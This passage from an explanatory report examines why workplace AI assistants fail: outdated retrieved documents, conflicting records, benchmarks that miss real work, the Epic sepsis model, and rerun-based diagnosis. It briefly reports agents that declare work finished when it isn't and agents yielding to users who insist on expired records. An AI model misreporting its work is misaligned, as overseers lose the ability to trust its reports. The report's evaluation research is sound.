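When the passages included an outdated one, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points, and wrong answers became three to five times as common. Irrelevant passages did far less damage. With no outdated passage present, increasing the number of irrelevant ones from two to six lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by less than half a point.

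The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the effect varied by model. Sorting them from newest to oldest raised Llama 70B's accuracy to 88.0% and lowered Qwen's to 40.8%. Making the search favour recent documents was only a partial fix. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

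These models are now old, and the study did not record whether they mentioned the conflict. Because the models could read the dates, many of the wrong answers would count as model errors under this report's definitions.

### When the old document stands alone

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests whether an outdated document can make a model abandon an answer it would otherwise get right. The paper collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies, so a 2020 memo that relies on the doctrine was correct when written but is now outdated.

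The researchers first asked each model the questions without any document and kept those it answered correctly. They then added one outdated document, labelled only with its year. On the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 37% of the time. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A company assistant may well have a similar instruction, because developers want it to use the company's documents rather than its general training.

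When given one outdated document, the newer GPT-5.5 failed on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly. The test documents were very short, often a single recommendation, so a real guideline might contain more clues to its age. However, the test may understate the danger to companies. A model can know current medical advice from training, but it is unlikely to know a firm's cancellation period, so nothing it has learned would contradict an old page.

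Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models use dates properly. They took 50 reversals and showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On one date the advice was still valid, and on the other it had lapsed. They then calculated

gap = share of old answers while valid − share of old answers after the advice lapsed.

A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

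| Model | Dates only | A sentence stating when the advice lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The two larger models applied stated end dates almost perfectly but rarely worked them out from publication dates. "Valid until 31 March" therefore helps them much more than "published in January". But people writing a rule seldom know when it will lapse, so somebody has to go back and add the end date to the old page when the new one appears.

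Software can also use dates to rank documents before the model sees them. When each set contained one current and two outdated documents, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

### A workplace where nobody deletes anything

Office records are messier than a pair of passages. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model planned 30 simulated projects in which colleagues shared results, found mistakes and sent corrections by chat, email and revised reports. The earlier versions stayed searchable among 7,140 records. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate of ten models overall, answered three kinds of question correctly.

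| Question | 10 records retrieved | 50 records retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| A stated fact or figure | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Which of several conflicting sources applies | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| What the value was at a particular time | 32.5% | 56.1% |

Contradictory records don't explain the whole difference. The search found only 41.3% of the needed records when it returned ten, and 57.0% when it returned fifty, so the model often lacked the correction. Questions that need several records are also generally harder. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.3% of questions that needed one text record and 51.5% of those that needed more. To isolate the effect of the conflicts, the researchers would have had to repeat the questions with the old versions removed.

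But removing old versions would also cause errors. In one project, a deadline moved from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked what the deadline had been just before the change, it gave the new one. A company that has to explain a price it charged a customer last year needs last year's price list, clearly marked as such.

### Do models mention the conflict?

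When a system picks the wrong one of two conflicting records, it does less harm if it tells the user that they conflict. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers put two incompatible facts in one text and asked models a question about them. With texts of about 1,000 words, almost every reply gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, which discourages any warning, but the models still failed to mention most of the contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction.

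When stored records conflict, an agent can act on one without pointing out the conflict. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 74 tasks in which a contact had both an expired and a current record, and a simulated user asked for the expired one. To pass, an agent had to point out the conflict before it sent anything. After human checking, pass rates ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.1 at 62%.

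Some of the agents that failed had noticed the problem. In one task, the database marked a phone number "Not in Use", and models such as GPT-5.1 gave in when the user insisted on using it. The scores therefore combine two weaknesses, missing a conflict and yielding to a user who is wrong. The two can easily occur together in an office, because the person asking may have the old number.

### Keeping claims beside live records

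Researchers at Sola Security, a security company, report a much better result in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026). They built a store of claims about an organisation's computer systems, taken from its documents, and tested it on a real production environment.

Software reduces each document to separate claims, such as "this account can give itself extra permissions". It attaches every source for the claim, with the exact wording, the date and the period it covers. If two sources contradict each other, the software keeps both claims and marks the conflict. A claim carries more weight if it has several sources, an authoritative source or a recent one. Once every source has expired, the claim becomes dormant but remains available for questions about the past. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could search these claims and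 query the current state of the systems.

In 30 tasks, a security report described a problem that no longer matched the live system. The agent pointed out the conflict in 29 of them (97%). It retrieved the right section of the report in 98% of cases, and retrieved live data with a query equivalent to the reference query in 91%.

Yavin and colleagues tested one system and did not run the same agent with ordinary document search, so the result doesn't establish that the store was responsible. The tasks named the asset and the finding to look for, which is easier than noticing an unexpected contradiction during other work. Every task contained a conflict, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The scoring also left open which source the agent should trust, a separate problem for a company that wants a single answer.

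Still, live data can provide an independent check that a second document can't. If a report lists backups as off, the agent can query the setting. The invented company has no such check on its renewals, because the customer database is itself the faulty record.

When there is no live check, it helps to state which record to trust. Gruenbaum and colleagues set a question about two conflicting deal amounts, in which a property on one record showed which system to rely on. Claude Fable 5.1 found that property in every run, but most runs with other models failed.

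### When no analyst reads the records first

The assistant shows the director only the total. Before companies had such assistants, she would probably have sent her question to an analyst, who would have seen the individual accounts while adding them up and might have recognised a customer who had supposedly left.

The Medicare error shows how late such a fault can be found. According to Thoughtworks, the query ran without failing and the rate passed the first user's review. A clinical reviewer noticed the problem days later, and finding and fixing the cause took weeks. Thoughtworks divides the agent's work into six steps, from understanding the request to presenting the figure, and argues that companies have automatic controls for every step except matching terms across systems. The article describes one unnamed organisation and comes from a firm that sells advice on such problems, so it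 illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

"Data Cascades" (Sambasivan et al., 2021), an interview study, describes how faults in data at the start of an AI project can surface much later, in the deployed system. A fault in a record that the model reads when it is asked a question is quicker to fix, because the model can use the corrected record in its next answer without being retrained, but earlier answers may already be in board papers.

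### The same records, used by people for years

A sceptical manager could reasonably object that the records were always this bad and the company managed. The assistant did not create the fault, and people also rely on old documents. None of the experiments above gave staff the same tasks as the models, so they can't show that an analyst would have done better.

However, the records may have been usable only because somebody was correcting their errors. Suppose the company's analyst always took the 480 closed accounts, left out the 60 trials and removed 20 customers whose names she recognised as renewals. Her figure was right every quarter, so nobody had a reason to repair the database. An assistant that takes over her work with the same records answers 420 instead of 400. Staff can also compensate by phoning the account manager, comparing the total with last quarter's or keeping a private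 list of corrections.

There is little published evidence for this, and the example here is a consultancy's observation rather than a study of how analysts work. Thoughtworks writes that experienced analysts know the two kinds of Medicare plan are mutually exclusive, but that companies rarely write this down as a rule a system can apply.

If the analyst did compensate, the wrong answer has two causes. The database contains a data error, and the assistant has a context gap because it lacks her knowledge that the database is unreliable. A written warning that some renewals appear under new account numbers would let the assistant tell the director that 420 is probably too high. To reach 400, it would also need the links between the accounts or another way to match the customers.

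## Why do systems that pass their tests still fail at work?

The invented company's assistant passed its fifty test questions before launch because the questions were all precise and the company checked only the format of the replies. A test can miss faults because its tasks differ from those at work, it includes information that the system doesn't get at work, it measures something other than usefulness, or it is run too few times.

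The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than a hundred experts, uses "evaluation gap" slightly differently from the earlier definition, to mean the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It concludes that benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and that testing before release can't anticipate every future failure. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses.

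### When the test has an easier mix of tasks

Suppose the assistant receives three kinds of request, and fails on 2% of lookups, such as a customer's renewal date, 10% of calculations, and 40% of vague requests like the director's. Its overall failure rate is the average of these three rates, weighted by each kind's share of the requests, so it depends on the mix.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of the test | Adds to the test's rate | Share of the work | Adds to the real rate |
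|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 2% | 80% | 1.6 points | 40% | 0.8 points |
| Calculation | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Vague request | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points | 35% | 14.0 points |
| All requests | | 100% | 5.1% | 100% | 17.3% |

The same system fails more than three times as often at work as in the test. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a test can easily end up with too many lookups and too few vague requests. Lookups have one clear answer, so they are the easiest questions to write and mark, and vague requests are hard to invent on purpose.

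A company can correct for the mix if it knows the failure rate for each kind of request. It could sort a few hundred logged requests into the three kinds and weight the failure rates by those shares instead of the test's. But a test of 100 questions with the mix above includes only five vague requests. If the assistant fails on 40% of vague requests, there is an 8% chance that it gets all five right (0.6⁵), and about a one-in-three chance that it fails on no more than one. The company would do better to include more vague requests in the test, then weight the results by each kind's share of the logged requests. No adjustment can account for a kind of request that the test leaves out.

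### When the test supplies what the work does not

Some of the tests described earlier gave systems help they would not get in an office, such as the experts' sentences in BIRD. Simulated conversations can help an agent in less obvious ways. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes two. The simulated customer may reveal a result that the agent has not yet produced, for instance by mentioning the refund amount before the agent has worked it out. The simulation may also move to the next expected stage by itself, so that the agent passes without doing anything. CARE's own simulation prevents both, because the customer sees only what a real customer would see, and a refund exists only if the agent requested it and the system carried it out. An agent that only announces a refund gets no credit, which matters because agents sometimes declare their work finished when it isn't.

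Most benchmarks also put everything the agent needs in one place. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service, gives an agent the tools to look up, change and refund a shop's orders. In a real company, one team may handle returns and another the product catalogue, and a newcomer has to find out who does what. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) measures how much this matters, using an environment called Incognita.

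The experiment used eighteen τ-bench tasks, such as returning part of an order or changing its delivery address, and set up each one in three ways. With direct access, the agent had all fifteen tools. With one intermediary, it had no tools and had to message a participant named Vega, who had them all. In the third setting, six participants each had some of the same tools and knowledge. The agent saw their names but not their jobs. Each participant handled only its own area and would not suggest whom to ask instead. Language models played the customer and all the other participants.

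The standard for success stayed the same throughout. The shop's database had to end in the correct state, and for seven tasks a language model also checked what the agent had told the customer. Four OpenAI models attempted every task three times in each setting and three times in the original τ-bench software, for a total of 864 trials.

| Model | Direct access | One intermediary | Six participants | Fall from one to six (points) |
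|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 76% | 13% | 63 ± 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 70% | 41% | 30 ± 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 74% | 63% | 11 ± 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 76% | 65% | 11 ± 21 |

The drops are calculated from unrounded figures, and the ± values give a 95% interval. All four models did worse with six participants, but the interval excludes zero only for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Hsu and Lu decided before the experiment not to treat an interval that includes zero as proof of no effect, so whether there is an effect on the two newer models remains open. Performance fell by 4 to 15 points between direct access and one intermediary, but the drop could be due to chance for every model.

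With six participants, 118 of the 216 runs failed, and in 94 of those the agent never tried to change the database. In the most common pattern, seen in 72 runs, the agent contacted the participant who held a missing fact but ended the task without getting it. With direct access, only 36 runs failed, and in 23 of those the agent had the information it needed but did not make the right changes.

Hsu and Lu warn that the simulated participants may have contributed to the 72 failures. The records don't show whether an agent asked badly or a participant refused a reasonable question or gave a wrong answer, and nobody checked how faithfully the participants played their parts. The third setting was also harsher than most offices in one respect, since a colleague who can't help will usually name somebody who can. So 13% is a poor estimate of how GPT-5.2 would do in a real company.

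On the direct test, the models' scores lay within 9 points of each other, but with eighteen tasks the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. A company choosing a model on those scores might have picked GPT-5.2, which scored highest. With six participants, the best and worst models were 52 points apart. This comparison was not planned in advance, and every difference that survived a stricter statistical test involved GPT-5.2, so it needs repeating with more tasks and other companies' models. The Era test with hidden facts also separated models that had tied on simpler questions.

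Tests can also have data errors. After a first batch of runs, Hsu and Lu found that eight of their eighteen task descriptions misrepresented the customer's side of the original task. They corrected the descriptions and reran 384 trials.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't fit to use

Programmers can check code automatically with tests, so software is a good place to compare automatic grading with human judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made this comparison twice.

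In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the project could merge (add to its official code) without substantial further work.

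Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still got the main function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. These are rough estimates by people who did not work on the projects, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software.

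The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used better judges and a larger sample. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software faults that counts an agent's repair as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR paid four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 repairs by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

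Reviewers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. The automatic score was on average 24 percentage points above the maintainers' score, or 35 points without the adjustment.

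The maintainers rejected repairs for three main reasons: the repair did not fix the fault, it broke other code, or it was poorly written by the project's standards. An automatic test ought to catch a repair that doesn't work, but it checks only the cases somebody thought to include, and it doesn't measure style.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier.

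Automatic grading can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR had maintainers review some repairs that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected repair for only one of 27 faults. At least in METR's sample, the tests passed bad repairs much more often than they rejected good ones.

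Similar gaps are likely in office work, where programs often can't check what makes a document usable. A test can confirm that the reply to the director contains 400, but it can't easily confirm that the reply explains the figure well enough for her to defend it to the board. Many of the agent replies that Jiang and colleagues tested were not clear enough for the reader.

### A sepsis alarm in live hospitals

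Hospitals had the same problem with an older kind of AI, a statistical formula rather than a language model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model against what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's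 AUC was 0.63. Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms, so only 12% of its alerts were correct.

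Much of the difference between the two results may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases by hospital billing codes. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and don't give the definition that matters to patients.

The model also based its predictions partly on antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning can count as correct in a test even though it comes too late to be useful. The researchers who later evaluated Epic's second model list this reliance on prescriptions as a possible reason for the poor results, along with the billing codes and the model's limited ability to work in other hospitals.

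Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more patients who had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. A hospital with many such patients therefore could not rely on results from a hospital with few.

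The patients in a single hospital can change too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The model may have become less accurate with the new patients, but many of them were extremely ill, and even correct alerts can disrupt overstretched staff.

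In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The second version also beat the first at every site.

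Hospitals would still need to test the system themselves. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts. The study also excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises ignoring the scores in that period. Those patients were 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

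How well the model appears to perform also depends on whether we count visits or individual scores. Of the visits with an alert, 13 to 26% involved sepsis. But staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one case that developed within four hours. Both calculations are correct, but the second is closer to a nurse's workload, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and the nurse has to decide what to do about the current one.

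### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the invented company replaces its fifty questions with 100 real requests, chosen at random and properly marked, and the assistant answers them all correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A system that passes all 100 of its tests could still fail on about 3% of requests. At 10,000 requests a month, that would be about 300 bad outputs. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

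| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the work. By testing 3,000 lookups, the company would learn almost nothing about how the system handles vague requests. Even 300 tests without a failure may not be enough for a task where one mistake is very costly, such as sending payments.

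Running each test once also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can succeed one time and fail the next. If a system completes a task 90% of the time, its chance of completing it in all of eight independent runs is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A manager who has it prepare the same report every week for eight weeks therefore has a 57% chance of getting at least one bad report.

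A system that averages 90% on a test of 100 tasks might have a 90% chance of completing each task on any run, or it might always complete 90 tasks and never complete the other ten. Running each task once won't show which system you have. After eight runs, the first system would have completed only about 43 tasks every time, while the second would have completed 90. The second is easier to manage because staff can learn which ten tasks to do themselves.

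Researchers sometimes report the opposite measure, as Pu and colleagues did when they required only one success in three attempts. A system that succeeds half the time would score 87.5% on that measure, although it would succeed three times in a row only 12.5% of the time. The measure is useful for finding out whether a system can do a task at all, but people in an office usually ask once and use what they get.

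Repeating the same tests doesn't replace writing new ones. Asking ten questions ten times each gives 100 results, but a fault that affects only other questions will not appear in them.

### How organisations test agents that are in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked people who build workplace agents how they test them (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main findings are based on the 86 surveyed systems that were in full or trial use.

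Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on users' reactions, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. The other five teams built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with experts and four by adapting existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The survey also asked how people check the agents' outputs, and respondents could choose several methods.

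| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A person checks the output | 74% |
| A second language model judges it | 52% |
| Fixed rules, such as a format check | 42% |

Only 31 people answered this question, so 74% is about 23 people. The paper's abstract says these systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the answers show only that people use it, not how much they rely on it. Pan and colleagues also recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they present the figures as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

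The interviews help explain why so few teams have a benchmark. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that adapts its agent to each client would need a separate test for each client. Many tasks also have results that can't be checked quickly. The first sign that an agent has made a mistake in preparing an insurance approval may be a lost payment or a delay in a patient's treatment. Software is an exception because programmers can run the code to check whether it works.

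Human checkers see real requests, which is an advantage over a test written in advance. Checking works best when the checker knows the right answer or can look it up. A director who doesn't know the trial rule won't notice that it is missing. Monitoring complaints has the same weakness, because users complain only about errors they notice. A system that produced only plausible wrong numbers might receive fewer complaints than one that often crashed.

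Some teams split the checking between a model and human experts. The model scores its confidence in each output, and the experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would discover the outputs that the model wrongly approves. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent also takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, which limits the damage a missed error can do.

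### The case for keeping benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap. Automatic tests can run repeatedly without anyone reading the results. In Hsu and Lu's experiment, one model's 54 runs with direct access cost about $14, whereas METR had to recruit four specialists and pay them by the hour to judge its 296 repairs.

Benchmarks are also repeatable. If the assistant's failure rate in live use rises from 10% to 15%, the company can't tell from that number whether a supplier's update made the model worse or users began to send harder requests. Running the same questions before and after the update helps separate the two explanations. The nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts in 2020 were similarly hard to interpret because the patients and the pressure on staff had changed at the same time.

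The most common defence of benchmarks is that they can still rank systems when their scores are too high. METR makes this point about its own results, and does not advise people to stop using benchmarks to compare models. For example, Epic's own tests showed that its second sepsis model improved on the first, and the independent study found an improvement at all four health systems, although its size and the number of false alarms varied.

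The defence holds if the test's bias affects all the systems about equally, which isn't always true. Suppose the assistant in the first table had a rival that fails on 4% of lookups, 12% of calculations and 20% of vague requests. On the test's mix of questions, the rival looks worse, failing 6.0% of the time compared with 5.1% for the assistant. On the real mix, the rival fails 11.6% of the time and the assistant 17.3%. The ranking reverses because the test includes few of the requests on which the rival is better.

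A public benchmark is therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of models to a few. To choose among those, the company needs to test them on questions from its own logs, in roughly the real proportions, with no more context than the system will have at work. To estimate how often the chosen system fails, the company needs people who know the right answers to mark a random sample of live outputs. Marking 100 outputs a month at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours.

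## How can an investigator tell which cause was responsible?

Suppose the assistant gives the director 460 instead of 400 because it counted the 60 trial accounts. A context gap, a retrieval error or a model error could each have caused this mistake.

An investigator can read the trace and label the step where the run went wrong. She can also do a replacement test, in which she supplies the missing instruction, fact or correct document, reruns the task and sees whether the answer is right. Reading the trace is quicker and shows her where to look, but only a replacement test checks whether the suspected cause made a difference.

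### What a trace can't settle

If a trace shows that the trial rule was missing from the model's input, the model can't have ignored it. But the trace doesn't show whether the model would have followed the rule if it had been included, or counted the trials anyway.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that labeling a finished trace can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite MAST, a list of failure types drawn from agents' traces, whose creators often saw missing or faulty checks in successful runs too. An investigator who reads only failed runs would miss this.

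Counts of labels can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce examined a safety benchmark that exposes agents to attacks. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content reached the agent in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the count mostly reflects how the benchmark's creators built it rather than any special danger in such responses. Similarly, if 85% of an office assistant's tasks involve document search, about 85% of its failures will involve search even if search causes none of them.

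### Running the task again

In a replacement test, the investigator restores the system to its state before the suspected mistake, changes one thing and lets the same model continue. She then repeats the run from the same point without the change. The effect of the change is

effect = success rate with the change − success rate without it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method on a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, chose one step in each run and proposed a replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, then let the original agent continue five times after the replacement action and five times after its original action. Grok 4.7's replacements had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences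 between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably.

The comparison runs matter because agents often recover by chance. Canale and Soulis chose tasks that the agents failed repeatedly, but 27.7% of the runs succeeded when the researchers restarted them at random steps without changing anything. A team that edits a prompt, reruns the task once and gets the right answer may therefore credit the edit with a success that would have happened anyway.

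One case also shows that a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check found that the agent's email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed four kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | Models that proposed it | Successes with it (of 5) | Successes without it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
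| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Changing the refund made the results worse. Changing the email and looking up the right order each seemed to help, but with only five runs, a difference of 3 to 0 could easily be chance. More than one correction can repair the same run, so a successful replacement doesn't prove that the investigator has found the only cause or the earliest one. Canale and Soulis replaced the agent's actions, whereas an investigator looking for a context gap would replace what the agent knew.

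The number of reruns an investigator needs depends on the size of the effect. If a system succeeds at rate p without a fix and at rate r with it, a standard approximation for the number of runs in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (r − p)².

Suppose an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a fix raises success from 50% to 90%, about 17 runs with the fix and 17 without it are enough. A rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 runs in each group, and a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. Few companies will run that many tests for one bad answer, so small contributing causes will usually stay uncertain.

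The reruns must also start from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed a final grade, but an investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed them.

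The customer database may have changed since the director asked her question, or a supplier may have updated the model. The investigator therefore needs a copy of the records from that day. Before trying any fix, she should also check that the original mistake recurs when she reruns the request unchanged.

Some debugging methods skip the rerun when it is difficult. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns tasks where it can, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict what the changed run would have achieved, and that prediction still needs testing.

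Even a real rerun may not show whether a suspected cause was responsible. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited the plans and messages of a team of agents and let the team continue. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes, and it confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the suspected causes. A fix that fails is evidence against the suspected cause only if the agents carried it out.

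### From the records to the model

Before testing anything, the investigator has to establish the correct answer and save the original instructions, trace and records. She should work on a copy of the system that can't send emails or change live records. After some unchanged reruns to find the normal success rate, she can test the possible causes in this order:

1. Check the records against an independent source, such as invoices. If they are wrong, correct the copy and rerun the task. If the answer is now right, there was a data error.
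2. Put the right passage in by hand, if a connected store contains it but the model did not receive it. An improvement points to a retrieval error.
3. Add the missing fact, after asking staff what they would need to know to do the task. If this helps, and the fact was in no connected store, there was a context gap.
4. State the requirement in full, including anything the requester took for granted. An improvement here points to a specification gap.
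5. Blame the model only if it still fails with all of this in place.

The order matters because an instruction can make up for almost any other fault. If the investigator begins by adding "leave out the 60 trial accounts" to the prompt, the answer will probably become 400 whether the rule was unwritten, the search missed it or the model overlooked it. The test would therefore hardly narrow down the cause. For the same reason, she should supply the rule and let the model work out the number. She should also keep each successful fix in place while she tests for other causes, because the wrong answer may have several.

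The following invented results show how the procedure could work for the answer of 460. This time the director named the financial quarter in her question. In 20 unchanged reruns, the assistant gives the answer 400 twice, because it occasionally excludes the accounts that the database marks as trials. Finance checks the 480 closed accounts against invoices and finds no mistakes, which rules out a data error.

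The reporting handbook, which is in a connected store, has a page with a rule to exclude "evaluation accounts". The trace shows that the search did not return this page. When the investigator pastes the page into the input, 8 of 20 runs are correct. In most of the others, the model mentions the rule but doesn't apply it to the accounts labelled "trial" in the database. Everyone in finance knows that the two terms mean the same thing, but nobody has written it down. When she adds a sentence explaining this, 19 of 20 runs are correct.

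The question and standing instructions already state what the director wants, so the fourth step adds nothing. The one remaining failure is a model error, because the model had everything it needed and subtracted wrongly.

To test the explanation by itself, the investigator removes the handbook page and keeps the explanatory sentence. Only 3 of 20 runs are correct. The original wrong answer therefore had two causes, a retrieval error and a context gap, and fixing only one would have left most runs wrong. If she had stopped after pasting in the page, she might have dismissed the search as a minor problem, since a rise from 2 to 8 correct runs could be chance.

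She could also replace the handbook page with an unrelated one of similar length. If the answers improved just as much, the trial rule would not explain the improvement.

The fifth step is the weakest because it relies on elimination, and the investigator may have overlooked something, such as a database tool that returned only part of a table. Giving the same inputs to another model provides some further evidence. If the second model usually succeeds, the inputs were probably adequate, but if it fails too, she should check them again.

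### Why shares of blame depend on the order

Managers often want to know how much of a problem each cause accounts for, so that they can divide a budget. When causes interact, this question may have no single answer. Suppose the company tests clearer instructions and added context on a large set of questions, with these invented success rates:

| | Existing context | Added context |
|---|---|---|
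| Existing instructions | 50% | 60% |
| Clearer instructions | 55% | 90% |

Together the two repairs add 40 points. If the company improves the instructions first, they add 5 points, and the context then adds 35. If the company starts with the context, it adds 10 points, and the instructions then add 30. Two investigators who agree on the measurements could therefore credit the instructions with an eighth of the improvement or with three quarters of it, depending on the order they use.

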